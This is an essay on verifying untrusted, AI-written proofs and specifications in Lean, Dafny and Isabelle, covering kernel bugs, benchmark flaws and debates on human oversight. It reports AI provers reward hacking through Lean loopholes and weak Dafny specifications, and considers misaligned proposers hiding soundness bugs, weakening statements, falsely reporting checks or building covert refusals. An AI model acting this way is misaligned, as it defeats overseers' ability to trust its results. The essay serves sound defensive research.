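The Fermat proof is written in Lean, the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians. An author writes source code that states a theorem and describes how to prove it. Lean's front end turns that description into a proof term, which spells out every step. The kernel, a small part of Lean, then checks the proof term.

In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type, much as 7 is an object of the type "whole number". For example, a proof of "P and Q" is a pair (*p*, *q*), in which *p* proves P and *q* proves Q. A proof of the theorem "if P and Q are true, then Q and P are true" is a function that takes any such pair and returns (*q*, *p*). The kernel checks that this function turns proofs of "P and Q" into proofs of "Q and P", and accepts it. If the function returned (*p*, *q*) instead, the types wouldn't match and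 the kernel would reject it.

Authors rarely write proof terms by hand. They use tactics, small programs that search for the term. Nobody has to trust the tactics, because the kernel rejects any faulty term they produce. An AI model can replace the tactics or their author without changing the kernel's job. In *Lecture 14*, a set of notes from an MIT course, Subramanian (2026) gives this as the reason Lean suits mathematics done with AI.

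The kernel also accepts axioms, which are statements without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three: two statements are equal if each implies the other, a proof can pick an object from any nonempty collection, and objects are equal once a definition has grouped them together. An untrusted author could add an axiom that asserts the theorem, and the kernel would accept a one-line proof based on it. Anyone checking a proof therefore has to list its axioms too. The list also exposes unfinished work, because Lean's placeholder for a missing step, "sorry", relies on an axiom that can prove anything.

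A Lean file can define new notation and tactics, and that code runs while Lean compiles the file. Mathematicians find this very useful, but a hostile author could use it to change how Lean interprets a statement or to tamper with the computer. An older version of Lean's reference manual separates "honest" attempts, which may contain mistakes, from attempts that may be intended to mislead. The current manual recommends a tool named Comparator for the second kind, and lists unaligned AI among the situations that call for it.

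Comparator works in four steps:

1. A trusted person writes a challenge file that contains the statement and no proof.
2. Comparator compiles the untrusted solution in a sandbox and exports its definitions and proof terms to a data file. The file is inert, which means that it contains no code that could run.
3. Outside the sandbox, Comparator confirms that the exported theorem matches the challenge and uses only permitted axioms.
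4. The kernel checks the exported proof from the beginning, and a checker written by someone else can do the same.

Comparator's documentation on Reservoir, the Lean package registry, lists the sandbox and the kernel among the things users still have to trust. If users turn on a second checker, only one of the kernel and the second checker has to be correct.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

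On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that there was no paper apart from a four-page note. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without sleep.

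A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, with nearly 300,000 theorems by more than 700 contributors. The certification follows four questions for AI-written proofs that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out nine days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

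Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted, so Alpöge could not adapt the statement to suit the proof, as KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out. Under that definition, the hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of *s* is ½.

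Dozens of people compiled the code for the Fermat proof without errors and got the same export file, but compiling can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the proof, he put the code in a sandbox in case it did something harmful, and his computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which solved the problem but added a machine from the proposer's side to the trusted base.

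To check that the code proves that statement and not a similar one, volunteers wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools, Comparator and the comparison mode of a checker named con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem exactly matches the statement in that file.

Is the proof valid? Several checkers examined the exported file, where no hidden code could interfere. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published the details on the evening of the release. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules compiled, that the main theorems use only the three standard axioms, and that the Mathlib files matched the official ones byte for byte. The exported proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes. Sutherland had these results by then:

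| Checker | What it is | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel, run again on the compiled files | The official checker, in C++ | Accepted all 175,187 modules |
| nanoda | An independent checker, in Rust | Accepted the full export in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
| con-leche | A checker in Lean with a proof of its own correctness | Accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
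| lean4lean | Another checker in Lean | Accepted all modules, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |

The official kernel was still checking the exported file that evening, and had accepted it by the time of the joint statement. An older release of con-leche had neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because it didn't support one kind of definition in it. This was a failure of completeness, and its only effect was the extra time needed to run a newer version.

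Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so a Claude model helped both to write the proof and to check it. A dishonest agent could report a check it never ran. Anyone can guard against this by repeating the checks. Sutherland posted the exported proof with digital fingerprints of every file, and con-leche needs only about 50 gigabytes of memory to check it.

According to KIberblick, nobody yet understood the proof on 22 November. Mathematicians knew the theorem was true before anyone could explain why, which is what a propose-then-check system is meant to make possible.

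### Bugs in the kernels

A kernel bug can be far more serious than a bug elsewhere in Lean. If the kernel accepts a proof of one contradiction, it will accept a proof of any statement, because everything follows from a contradiction. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that such bugs have turned up in many proof assistants, including Isabelle.

AI has made soundness bugs easier to find. In March 2026, a search with the model Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of falsehood in the proof assistant Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. In July, Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean 4.32.1, released on 22 July, fixed it. According to the release notes (2026), only code running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug. Such code could already get false proofs accepted by cruder means, and users of Comparator were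 not affected.

The next bug did affect them. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any whole number greater than zero, and keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number *N* with 3*N* + 1, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Kumar's disproof was false, but it passed Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda.

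Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour, according to a postmortem by Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The bug was in the kernel's code, which had failed to carry out one of its checks, and not in Lean's underlying logic.

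More fixes followed in August. Lean's notes for version 4.33.0 (2026) list a bug that could have let a false proof past Comparator if nobody used an outside checker. Lean's notes for version 4.33.1 (2026) describe another bug, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported using the company's internal models. An OpenAI agent then used it to build two different false proofs.

Within about a month, people using AI found several ways to make one of the most closely studied proof checkers accept something false. They were looking for bugs to report, and the developers fixed them quickly. A misaligned proposer that found such a bug first would have no reason to report it. But it would have trouble keeping the benefit, because an exported proof is a permanent file that anyone can run through a repaired kernel years later. Unlike an order for tampered USB hubs, which does its damage once, a false theorem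 has to pass every future check. Rechecking helps much less if someone acts on the proof immediately, for example by running a program it supposedly shows to be safe.

### When a second checker helps

Suppose each of two checkers would miss one in 1,000 flawed proofs. If their faults are independent, one in a million flawed proofs will get past both. If they share the same fault, the second checker adds nothing, and one in 1,000 will still get through.

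Checkers can share faults for several reasons. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its programmers had carried over that part from the official kernel. Programs that use the same arithmetic library can inherit its errors. Nanoda has its own code in a different programming language, but one of the false proofs behind the August fixes passed both nanoda and the official kernel. Nanoda rejected others that the kernel had accepted.

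The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of proof checkers, gives some idea of how common shared faults are. In late November 2026 it ran 36 checkers, written in languages that included COBOL and Fortran, on 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel rejected all of them, but nine checkers accepted at least one, and six of those nine accepted the same one. Some of the six are variants of one another, which makes the overlap less surprising. The tests also consist of known tricks, so a perfect score is little evidence that a checker has no undiscovered bugs.

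Even checkers with independent faults give less protection against a proposer that looks for those faults. One proof can contain a separate trick for each checker, which is how the Collatz disproof passed two checkers through two unrelated bugs. The one-in-a-million figure doesn't apply to such a proof. When bugs can be combined like this, fooling both checkers takes roughly the sum of the effort needed to fool each, rather than the product.

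A second checker still helped, because the current version of nanoda would have rejected the disproof. Its developers had fixed the nanoda bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. If it had, the public record of fixes also showed the model which bugs remained in checkers that people had not yet updated. Lean's notes for version 4.32.2 (2026) accordingly advise anyone who may face malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

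### A checker with its own proof

Adding more checkers makes an attack harder, but only a proof that a checker is sound can rule it out. Mario Carneiro has worked for years on such a proof for the checker lean4lean. *Lean4Lean* (2026) reports progress on the proof and says that lean4lean can check all of Mathlib, running 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel.

Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, decided in July 2026 that the bugs were too urgent to wait for that. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a first attempt, made with Claude, at a checker that would justify each step in a simpler logical system. Every accepted proof would then come with a second proof in set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics. The program handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow.

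Con-leche, the checker that came out of this work, relies instead on a single general proof that it can't accept a proof of a false statement. Once that proof is done, the checker can run at full speed. According to the joint statement on the Riemann proof, both con-leche and con-ron, a related checker in Rust, have such proofs. Their guarantee also covers possible flaws in Lean's logic, which comparing several checkers can't detect if they all follow that logic.

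The guarantee depends on set theory. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so a proof that Lean's logic is consistent must assume something that Lean's own rules can't prove. Few mathematicians would worry about relying on set theory. The more practical concerns are that the guarantee also depends on the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program, the computer that runs it, and the formal description of what the checker should do. Con-leche was only a few months old when the Riemann proof appeared, and fewer people had examined it than had examined the official kernel.

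### Evidence about intent

Most of the known false proofs came from people who asked an AI model to look for bugs. They show what the models can do, but not what they would do when asked only for a theorem. Breitner writes that he has not seen any agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being explicitly asked, apart from publicity stunts in which people made an agent look sneaky. Rute (2025), in a December post on Lean's online forum, also described such exploits as rare so far.

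*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) found that at least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean, relied on a bug in Lean's front end. Lean reported success even though the theorems had never passed the kernel's ordinary check. The developers have since fixed the bug.

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, found more cases in the smaller version of the model. They ran it on 659 problems from an American university competition and listed the axioms behind every proof that compiled. Some apparent successes depended on the placeholder for a missing step, which a search for the word "sorry" had failed to find. There were 4 of these with 32 attempts per problem and 8 with 128. When the model worked inside a program that explored many approaches and favoured the promising ones, the counts were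 11 and 19. Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the higher counts to that program, but the same model produced more false successes when it had more attempts.

The model may have cheated unknowingly. Its developers rewarded proofs that Lean accepted, so training reinforced any habit that led to acceptance, whether or not the proof was real, which is known as reward hacking. Ammanamanchi and colleagues predict that provers trained this way will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. De Moura makes the same prediction in the slides of *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*. Three proofs are too few to establish such a general claim, and all the DeepSeek cases involved the front end rather than the kernel. But they show that a prover can come to depend on a loophole without anyone telling it to look for one.

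Breitner's observation is reassuring about ordinary use of current models, but less so about a model trying to hide what it was doing, because a successful exploit would look like a valid proof until someone found the bug.

### A bet on the next false proof

In September 2026 two specialists publicly bet $256 on whether an AI-written false proof will fool experts within a year. A proof counts only if it passes the proof checker Comparator and at least two experienced Lean programmers spend time on it and need at least 48 hours to find the flaw. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a statement that doesn't mean what it seems to mean.

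A specialist with a background in formal methods and computer security expects this to happen. The specialist argues that investors and AI companies will train models heavily on Lean because it can mark their answers automatically, and that models trained for reward have repeatedly cheated. The specialist adds that it's unclear whether OpenAI's researchers went looking for all the bugs they reported, or whether some turned up because a model was cheating in training. Experience in security also shows that no system is ever completely safe, and some attacks have even exploited the physics of memory chips.

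The other, a programmer who writes and reviews extensions to Lean, agrees with much of this and expects both more kernel bugs and models that exploit them. The two disagree about how long experts would stay fooled. Tricks tend to be brittle, so a false proof that passes the kernel often looks wrong when someone examines it another way. For example, writing the faulty definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary source code produces an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Code that interferes with Lean also has to call a few distinctive functions, which reviewers can search for. However capable the model is, its proof has to end up as an inert file, which experts can take apart safely.

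Both bettors consider the Collatz disproof a weaker case than the one they are betting on. The security specialist concedes that any reviewer, including an AI model, could see that it was a cheat.

The Lean programmer's arguments are convincing for a short proof but less so for a small trick buried in a huge one. The programmer shares that worry, because AI models can easily produce 100 million lines. The Riemann proof, which appeared about two months into the bet, had 17 million lines. Nobody could have reviewed it by hand in 48 hours, so accepting it meant relying on the checkers. Those checkers now included con-leche, which has a verified kernel, and the Lean programmer had named a verified kernel as one of the developments that could prevent such a trick altogether. But a verified kernel does not protect against a misleading theorem statement, and the Lean programmer admits giving that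 possibility little attention.

### A short statement that experts had already vetted

Mathematicians could settle the validity of the Riemann proof in a day partly because nobody had to argue about what it was supposed to prove. The hypothesis had been public for 167 years, and its formal version takes two lines. Those lines depend on much other material. The file Sutherland used for the comparison contains 51,692 declarations, which include the statements of the hypothesis and four related theorems, along with the parts of Mathlib they depend on. But mathematicians had built and used that supporting material for other purposes before this proposer had any reason to influence it.

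Axiom, an AI company, recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Buzzard explains on Xena that Mathlib lacks most of the necessary definitions, so the statement relies on an AI-written library. A reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions in that library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks that by far the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

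That is good evidence if the proposer is honest, because a slip in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false and impossible to prove. It's much weaker if the proposer is dishonest and also wrote the definitions, since it could have chosen ones that make the theorem easy to prove. Specifications for software and for the actions of AI agents are usually more like Axiom's statement than the Riemann hypothesis. They tend to be long and new, and AI models increasingly write them, as they did for Moon and Varshney's containment proofs.

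## When the specification says too little

AI companies measure their provers on benchmarks of problems translated from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. A prover gets credit for a problem when Lean accepts its proof. But the kernel confirms only that the proof establishes the Lean statement, so the credit means little if the translation is wrong. Mathematicians have scrutinized few of these statements nearly as closely as they did the Riemann hypothesis.

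### An audit of five benchmarks

In June 2026 Ammanamanchi and colleagues published an audit of five widely used Lean benchmarks and their forks, which are ports and corrected copies made by other people. The audit covered 13 collections with about 10,000 problems.

Researchers wrote 12 small programs that search Lean statements for known traps. Many of the traps exist because Lean gives every arithmetic operation an answer, even where mathematicians would say there is none. Dividing 2 by 0 gives 0, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 if both are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). When a search program finds a subtraction *a* − *b* of natural numbers, it tries to prove from the problem's assumptions that *b* is no larger than *a*, and it reports the subtraction only if the attempt fails. Other programs look for small values that make the theorem false, or try to prove that its assumptions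 contradict each other.

The search produced 4,833 findings. Of these, 398 have a certificate that a machine can check, such as specific numbers that refute the theorem.

Neither number is an error rate. Forks repeat the same problems, so one faulty statement can count several times. Two forks of the benchmark miniF2F contain identical statements, and each adds the same 74 findings. Several programs can also flag the same statement. Most findings are only warnings, and in a sample of 55 warnings from one benchmark, 13 were false alarms. Of the 398 certified faults, 208 are in a single benchmark, ProverBench. The programs also miss faults, because they can't check whether a well-formed statement means the same thing as the original problem.

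Problem 5164 in the benchmark FormalMath shows what truncated subtraction can do. Let *M* be the set of numbers *a*² + 1 and *N* the set of numbers *b*² − 4*b* + 5, where *a* and *b* are positive whole numbers. Since *b*² − 4*b* + 5 equals (*b* − 2)² + 1, choosing *b* = *a* + 2 shows that every member of *M* is also in *N*. *N* also contains 1, which *M* doesn't, so *M* is a smaller set inside *N*. The Lean theorem should state exactly that, but it uses natural numbers, so *b*² − 4*b* becomes 0 whenever it ought to be negative:

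| *b* | *b*² − 4*b* + 5 | The same expression in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |

*M* is still {2, 5, 10, 17, …}, but *N* has become {5, 10, 17, …}. *N* no longer contains 2, so the theorem is false. Instead, *N* is now a subset of *M*.

A sound checker rejects any purported proof of a false theorem, so false statements only make provers look worse than they are. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements, one prover went from solving none to solving three, and another from none to two.

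Other faults make a theorem too easy. One problem in the benchmark CombiBench concerned an infinite repeating word whose shortest period was *N* letters. The Lean version assumed that no number smaller than *N* was a period. But 0 is smaller than *N*, and it counts as a period because every word matches itself after a shift of zero letters. The assumption was therefore impossible to satisfy. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a short proof that had nothing to do with the problem. CombiBench's developers have since corrected the statement.

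A misaligned proposer could exploit only faults that make a theorem too easy to prove. AI provers that nobody suspects of bad intentions already find such faults. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention the AI prover Aristotle, which solved one of Paul Erdős's open problems, but in a weaker version than the mathematician had intended. Nobody noticed the difference until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

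People and AI translators made these mistakes unintentionally, but a proposer that wrote its own statements could introduce others on purpose. The guidelines in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* require a Lean expert to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim when the theorem isn't already stated in Mathlib.

### Training a model to satisfy Dafny

A model that proves a weak statement gets one undeserved success. If developers also train it on its successes, it can learn to rely on weak statements. Tan's 2026 MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, describes a case in Dafny, the language Moon and Varshney used for their containment proofs.

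Each task gave a model with 7 billion parameters a specification and an empty program to fill in. Dafny's verifier then tried to prove that the finished program met the specification. The model earned full reward if the proof succeeded and partial reward if the program only compiled. The run called the verifier about 200,000 times.

On tasks held back from training, the average reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581, which looked like a large gain in skill. The reward included partial credit, so this doesn't mean that 58% of the programs passed. Tan examined the answers that the system had saved throughout the run for five of these tasks. The programs that passed were often very short, and the answers changed less and less as training went on.

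The specification for a packing puzzle about cowbells required only that the answer be zero or more, so the model wrote a program that always returned 0. In a task about the area of a farm, the specification contained a function that calculated the required answer, *ab* − *a* − *b* + 1, and the model's program just called that function. The model also increasingly used standard templates that compiled but didn't pass, since these earned partial reward.

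The farm program gives the right answer for every farm, so a user would have no reason to complain, even though the model avoided the exercise. The cowbell program is useless, but the verifier correctly accepted it. Because every verdict was correct, the verifier's output could not have revealed the problem, and someone had to compare the programs with what the tasks were meant to require. Five tasks are too few to show how much of the rise in reward came from such shortcuts.

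Tan next had the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 score each task in a larger collection on how faithful its specification was, how much of the solution the specification gave away, and how difficult the task was. Filtering on these scores kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks, including only 196 of the 677 from the original source. In a new training run on the filtered tasks, the reward on held-back tasks peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. Losing the shortcuts probably explains part of the drop. But the filter also removed easy tasks, and the new run used a different answer format, so the comparison can't show how large that part is.

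### Rewarding stronger specifications

Developers could instead train models to write more complete specifications. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this with SpecRL in *Reinforcement Learning with Negative Tests as Completeness Signal for Formal Specification Synthesis*. In SpecRL, the model writes a Dafny specification for an existing program. If training rewarded only passing the verifier, the model could write a specification that requires nothing, because every program satisfies it.

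SpecRL therefore also tests each specification on outputs that the program never produces. For example, a program that returns the largest number in a list returns 5 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, so it never returns 3, 14 or 100 for that list. A specification that only requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list rules out 3 but allows 14 and 100. If it also requires the result to be in the list, it rules out all three.

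A specification earns a reward of 0.05 if the system can extract it from the model's answer, another 0.15 if it compiles and another 0.30 if the verifier confirms that the program satisfies it. The remaining 0.50 depends on the share of impossible outputs the specification rejects. Under these rules alone, an empty specification would earn 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed verification would earn 0.20. Huang and colleagues therefore give zero reward to specifications that are always true or apply to no input. Changing the program or adding unproved assumptions also earns zero.

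No model was trained without the rule against empty specifications, so the rule's effect is unknown. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, removing the reward for rejecting impossible outputs lowered the share of them rejected from 22.2% to 19.1%. Removing the reward for passing the verifier instead raised that share to 29.4%, but fewer than 2% of the specifications passed, compared with 4.4% under the full method. The higher share may not be an improvement, because a specification that rejects everything also rejects every impossible output.

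On the main test set, the full method raised the share of impossible outputs that the 7-billion-parameter model's specifications rejected from 18.2% to 24.3%, and to 27.0% when the model had eight attempts. The specifications still failed to reject about three-quarters of these outputs.

Some individual results were much better. One program searches a list for an item by name. The dataset's specification requires a match to exist whenever the program reports one, but it sets no condition for reporting that there is no match. A program that always answers "not found" would therefore satisfy it. If the list held suspended suppliers, that program would clear every one of them. The SpecRL model's specification covers both answers and rejected all eight impossible outputs in the test, while the dataset's rejected two.

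Each program has a short list of impossible outputs, about 12 on average. A model that could predict the list could write a specification that excludes those outputs and little else.

### A system in which nobody trusts the agents

The project that Philipp described in November 2026 protects its specifications better. It produces checkers for the answers of automated solvers, such as the claim that a formula has no solution. AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, write all the specifications, programs and proofs. A person decides what to build and reviews the specifications, but nobody reads the programs or proofs.

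The agents build most checkers in four steps:

1. They write a specification in the proof assistant Isabelle, along with a proof that a checker following it is sound. Isabelle then generates a working checker from these definitions.
2. Other agents search the specification for counterexamples, and the person judges whether it says what was meant. The system then freezes it. An agent that finds it unworkable can submit evidence but can't edit it.
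3. Separate agents write a much faster checker in the programming language Rust. They prove it sound with a different tool, Verus, using a line-by-line copy of the specification.
4. Another agent rebuilds everything from a clean state and repeats all the tests, because an agent's evidence about its own work doesn't count.

When a user runs both checkers, a false certificate has to pass both. A published list includes every component users still have to trust.

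Verus relies on the solver z3, in which researchers have found dozens of errors that could make it approve false claims. The agents therefore modified z3 to produce certificates and examined them with the project's own checkers. The system certified all 3,726 answers that Verus had needed from z3 for 20 pieces of software, 3,710 of them with two checkers and 16 with one. The 20 pieces were the project's three Rust checkers and 17 of its own examples, so the result is weak evidence about how the system would do on other people's code. For clingo, a solver for logic programs, two further checkers both accepted 15,662 proofs, and all of this ran on one laptop.

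Philipp also measured how well verification detects faults. An automatic tool made 500 small changes to verified code, for example by deleting a line or swapping two values. Of the 492 altered versions that compiled, verification rejected 396, or 80.5%.

Most of the 96 changes that survived verification were harmless or affected only example code. In 32 cases, the altered checker only rejected more certificates, which a soundness theorem allows. But five changes affected the code that reports the verdict. The proof covered the checker's decision but not the step that chooses which message to print, so one altered checker passed verification even though it printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. The agents extended the proof to that step, and verification then caught all 23 faults of this type that they tried. The code that prints the message is still outside the proof, so the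 system freezes it.

The agents' own tests were less reliable. In one trusted component that reads input files, they missed 15 of 18 deliberately inserted faults, three of which could have let false claims through. The agents added 101 tests, which now catch all 18. The formal description of another component failed four of its six independent reviews, although the agents' own validation had reported complete success every time.

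Philipp tested the system by attacking it, which is called a red-team exercise. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but the exercise found six gaps, all in the tools and procedures around the checkers. At first, 14 of 61 planted defects got through, and none did after the fixes. The second test used the same defects that the fixes were written for, so it doesn't show how the system would handle new ones. Philipp also warns that the surrounding tools can't guard against an agent that deliberately disables them.

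### A flaw that the specification permits

One gap remains because the frozen specification for one of the checkers requires only soundness, meaning that the checker never accepts a false claim. An agent could satisfy this specification with a checker that refuses valid certificates whenever some hidden condition holds, or with one that secretly sends a copy of its input to someone else.

Philipp didn't build either program, but the argument doesn't depend on an experiment. The proof tools check whether the code complies with the specification, which it does. The surrounding tools look for known ways of evading verification, but this code doesn't evade it. Ordinary tests would reveal the refusals only if they happened to satisfy the hidden condition.

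Such refusals become serious if an untrusted agent can choose which certificates to refuse. For instance, a tool that clears software updates could keep failing to clear the one update that fixes a security hole.

A reviewer can catch this only by reading the specification and asking what it leaves out. The reviewer could then demand a proof that the checker is also complete, or an argument that the program sends its input nowhere else.

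### How much is left to read

In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) argues that this division of labour makes it practical for people to oversee AI. Hardly anyone could check a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem line by line, but the theorem is short, so a person can check that the Lean statement expresses it and leave the proof to the kernel. Miranda accepts that proving the wrong statement does more harm than proving nothing, but considers a translation far easier to check than a proof.

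Philipp's figures partly support this. The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust, while the specifications and their copies came to about 5,100 lines, so the reviewer had about 4% as much to read. But 5,100 lines of formal logic is far more than the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, and an omission can be anywhere in it.

Formal proof doesn't rule out sloppy work either. A careless definition can make a theorem trivial, as the period of zero did. An AI model that has to verify a complicated program may write a simpler version and prove that correct instead, leaving the bugs in the original. A proof that a translation from Python to Lean preserves a program's behaviour might depend on assuming that the program always finishes. The kernel would accept all of these proofs.

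A proof about a program usually assumes that the compiler and the computer chip work correctly. Describing them in the specification too makes the guarantee cover more, but it also makes the specification longer, so people have more to check.

### Testing the specification itself

The most direct way to test a specification is to look for a counterexample, an output that is clearly wrong but that the specification allows. For example, a specification for the program that finds the largest number is too weak if it allows the output 100 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5. Failing to find a counterexample is only weak evidence that a specification is strong enough. The search in the Lean audit tried small values, such as whole numbers from −10 to 10, so it would miss a fault that appears only at 1,000.

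A surprisingly short proof can also reveal that a statement is too weak, as it did with the Erdős problem. This only works if the prover submits the proof where someone will look at it. A misaligned proposer could notice the same weakness and save it to exploit later.

Mutation testing, which Philipp used, alters the program but not the specification. If the altered program still passes, the specification may be missing something. The method can find gaps that nobody thought to look for, but only those that a small change can expose. Deleting a line or swapping two values will hardly ever produce a program that secretly copies its input. Someone also has to judge which of the altered programs that pass are harmless and which are serious. In Philipp's project, an AI agent did this.

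A completeness theorem goes further because it covers every case, so it rules out hidden refusals by a checker. For an ordinary program, the corresponding proof shows that the specification allows only one output for each input. The stronger specification for the largest number meets this condition on any nonempty list. If two results were both in the list and both at least as large as everything in it, each would be at least as large as the other, so they would be equal. Every program verified against this specification must therefore return the same answer for a given list. But the proof doesn't show that this is the answer people wanted, and it doesn't restrict what else the program does while computing it.

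People can also compare two specifications written separately from the same description. If they disagree, at least one is wrong or the description is unclear. Philipp ran two checkers on 14,555 cases and found six differences in how they read their input files. Comparing theorem statements can be harder, because showing that two versions are equivalent may require a proof in Lean even when mathematicians treat them as interchangeable.

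AI models can help with the comparison, though not reliably. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked several models to compare 92 Lean statements with the original problems. The most accurate model caught 87% of the known errors, but about 70% of its alarms were false.

Authors working separately can also make the same mistake. The agents in Philipp's project had no access to each other's output, but nearly all of them ran the same model, and he warns that separating them doesn't make their errors independent. If the original description never mentions copying data, both specifications will probably leave it out. An untrusted AI that helped write both could also deliberately make the same omission in each, and comparing them would show no difference.

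## Checkers that are people or trained models

Nobody can fully specify what makes a research plan, a policy argument or an engineering design good, so the checker has to be a person or an AI model trained to judge as people do. Whether an untrusted AI can defeat such a checker is a pressing question for AI safety research itself, because some AI companies hope to have AI models do much of that research, and people would have to decide which results to act on.

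### Can people tell good proposals from bad ones?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, thinks that training an AI on people's verdicts will teach it to exploit their mistakes. In the discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, Yudkowsky imagines that the funder Open Philanthropy wants an AI to say honestly whether the funder's forecasts about AI are groundless. Suppose the funder runs essay contests about its own errors, and the judges always give the prize to someone who says that the risk from AI is even smaller than they thought. An AI trained on those verdicts would learn to write reassuring essays. Yudkowsky accepts that developers who can recognise a solution can often train an AI to produce one. But where the judges are wrong, the same training rewards exploiting their errors, and Yudkowsky says MIRI would have this problem too.

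A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* objects that choosing plans because they look promising to a reviewer also favours plans that fool the reviewer. Wentworth supported this in 2022 with a counting argument. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ possible documents would look like good safety plans and 2¹⁰⁰ of them are good. A convincing document drawn at random then has a one in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being good, and picking the most convincing ones does not improve those odds.

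Christiano replied that, by the same count, nearly all convincing work by people would be bad, however skilled they were, so the count must leave out something important. People don't choose what to write at random. Christiano suggested imagining hiring a capable person with no scruples. If the review is short, fooling the reviewer is clearly easier than doing good work. If it is long and equally well-informed critics point out holes, Christiano expects good work to become the easier way to win approval. Wentworth answered that human authors can at least examine how they reached their own conclusions, whereas an AI could present reasoning that people find clear but that it didn't use to reach its conclusion.

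*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024) claims that if you thoroughly research almost any object in your house, you will find that it is bad in ways you never noticed and would have paid to avoid. For example, your desk and screen may hold your neck at an awkward angle, and you only find out when it hurts. Since buyers don't notice such flaws, companies have little reason to fix them. Wentworth expects safety research delegated to AI to go wrong in the same way.

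One commenter objected that Christiano had claimed only that checking a thing is easier than making it, not that checking is easy. Most people can tell that a water bottle doesn't leak, but they couldn't make one. Wentworth replied that the plan fails if even one property that everyone's survival depends on is hard to check. His reply seems right for a propose-then-check system, because a checker can use far less effort than the proposer and still miss the one flaw that matters.

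Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, took the other side in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), arguing that evaluation is easier than generation in games, consumer products, most jobs and probably research. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large AI conference, takes over 1,000 hours, while four reviewers might spend 12 hours on it in total. Separate committees still agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, though chance alone would produce 62.5% agreement if each committee accepted a random quarter of the papers.

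Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, doesn't expect people to judge difficult work alone. A person who could never find a bug in a large program can often confirm it when an AI assistant points to it, Leike notes. If the assistant's claim is itself hard to confirm, a second assistant can help check it. Leike admits that as these layers of checking build up, it becomes hard to know when to trust an assistant.

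These views lead to different predictions. If Yudkowsky is right, training an AI on people's approval should raise its approval rate without a matching rise in quality. If Wentworth is right, thorough investigations of randomly chosen products or plans should usually uncover serious flaws that buyers or reviewers missed. Wentworth says this is very testable, but very expensive to test. Leike and Christiano's view would gain support if people with AI help kept finding hidden flaws as the AI hiding them became more capable. Leike suggested that reviewers agreeing no more often than chance would count against it.

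### Training on human approval

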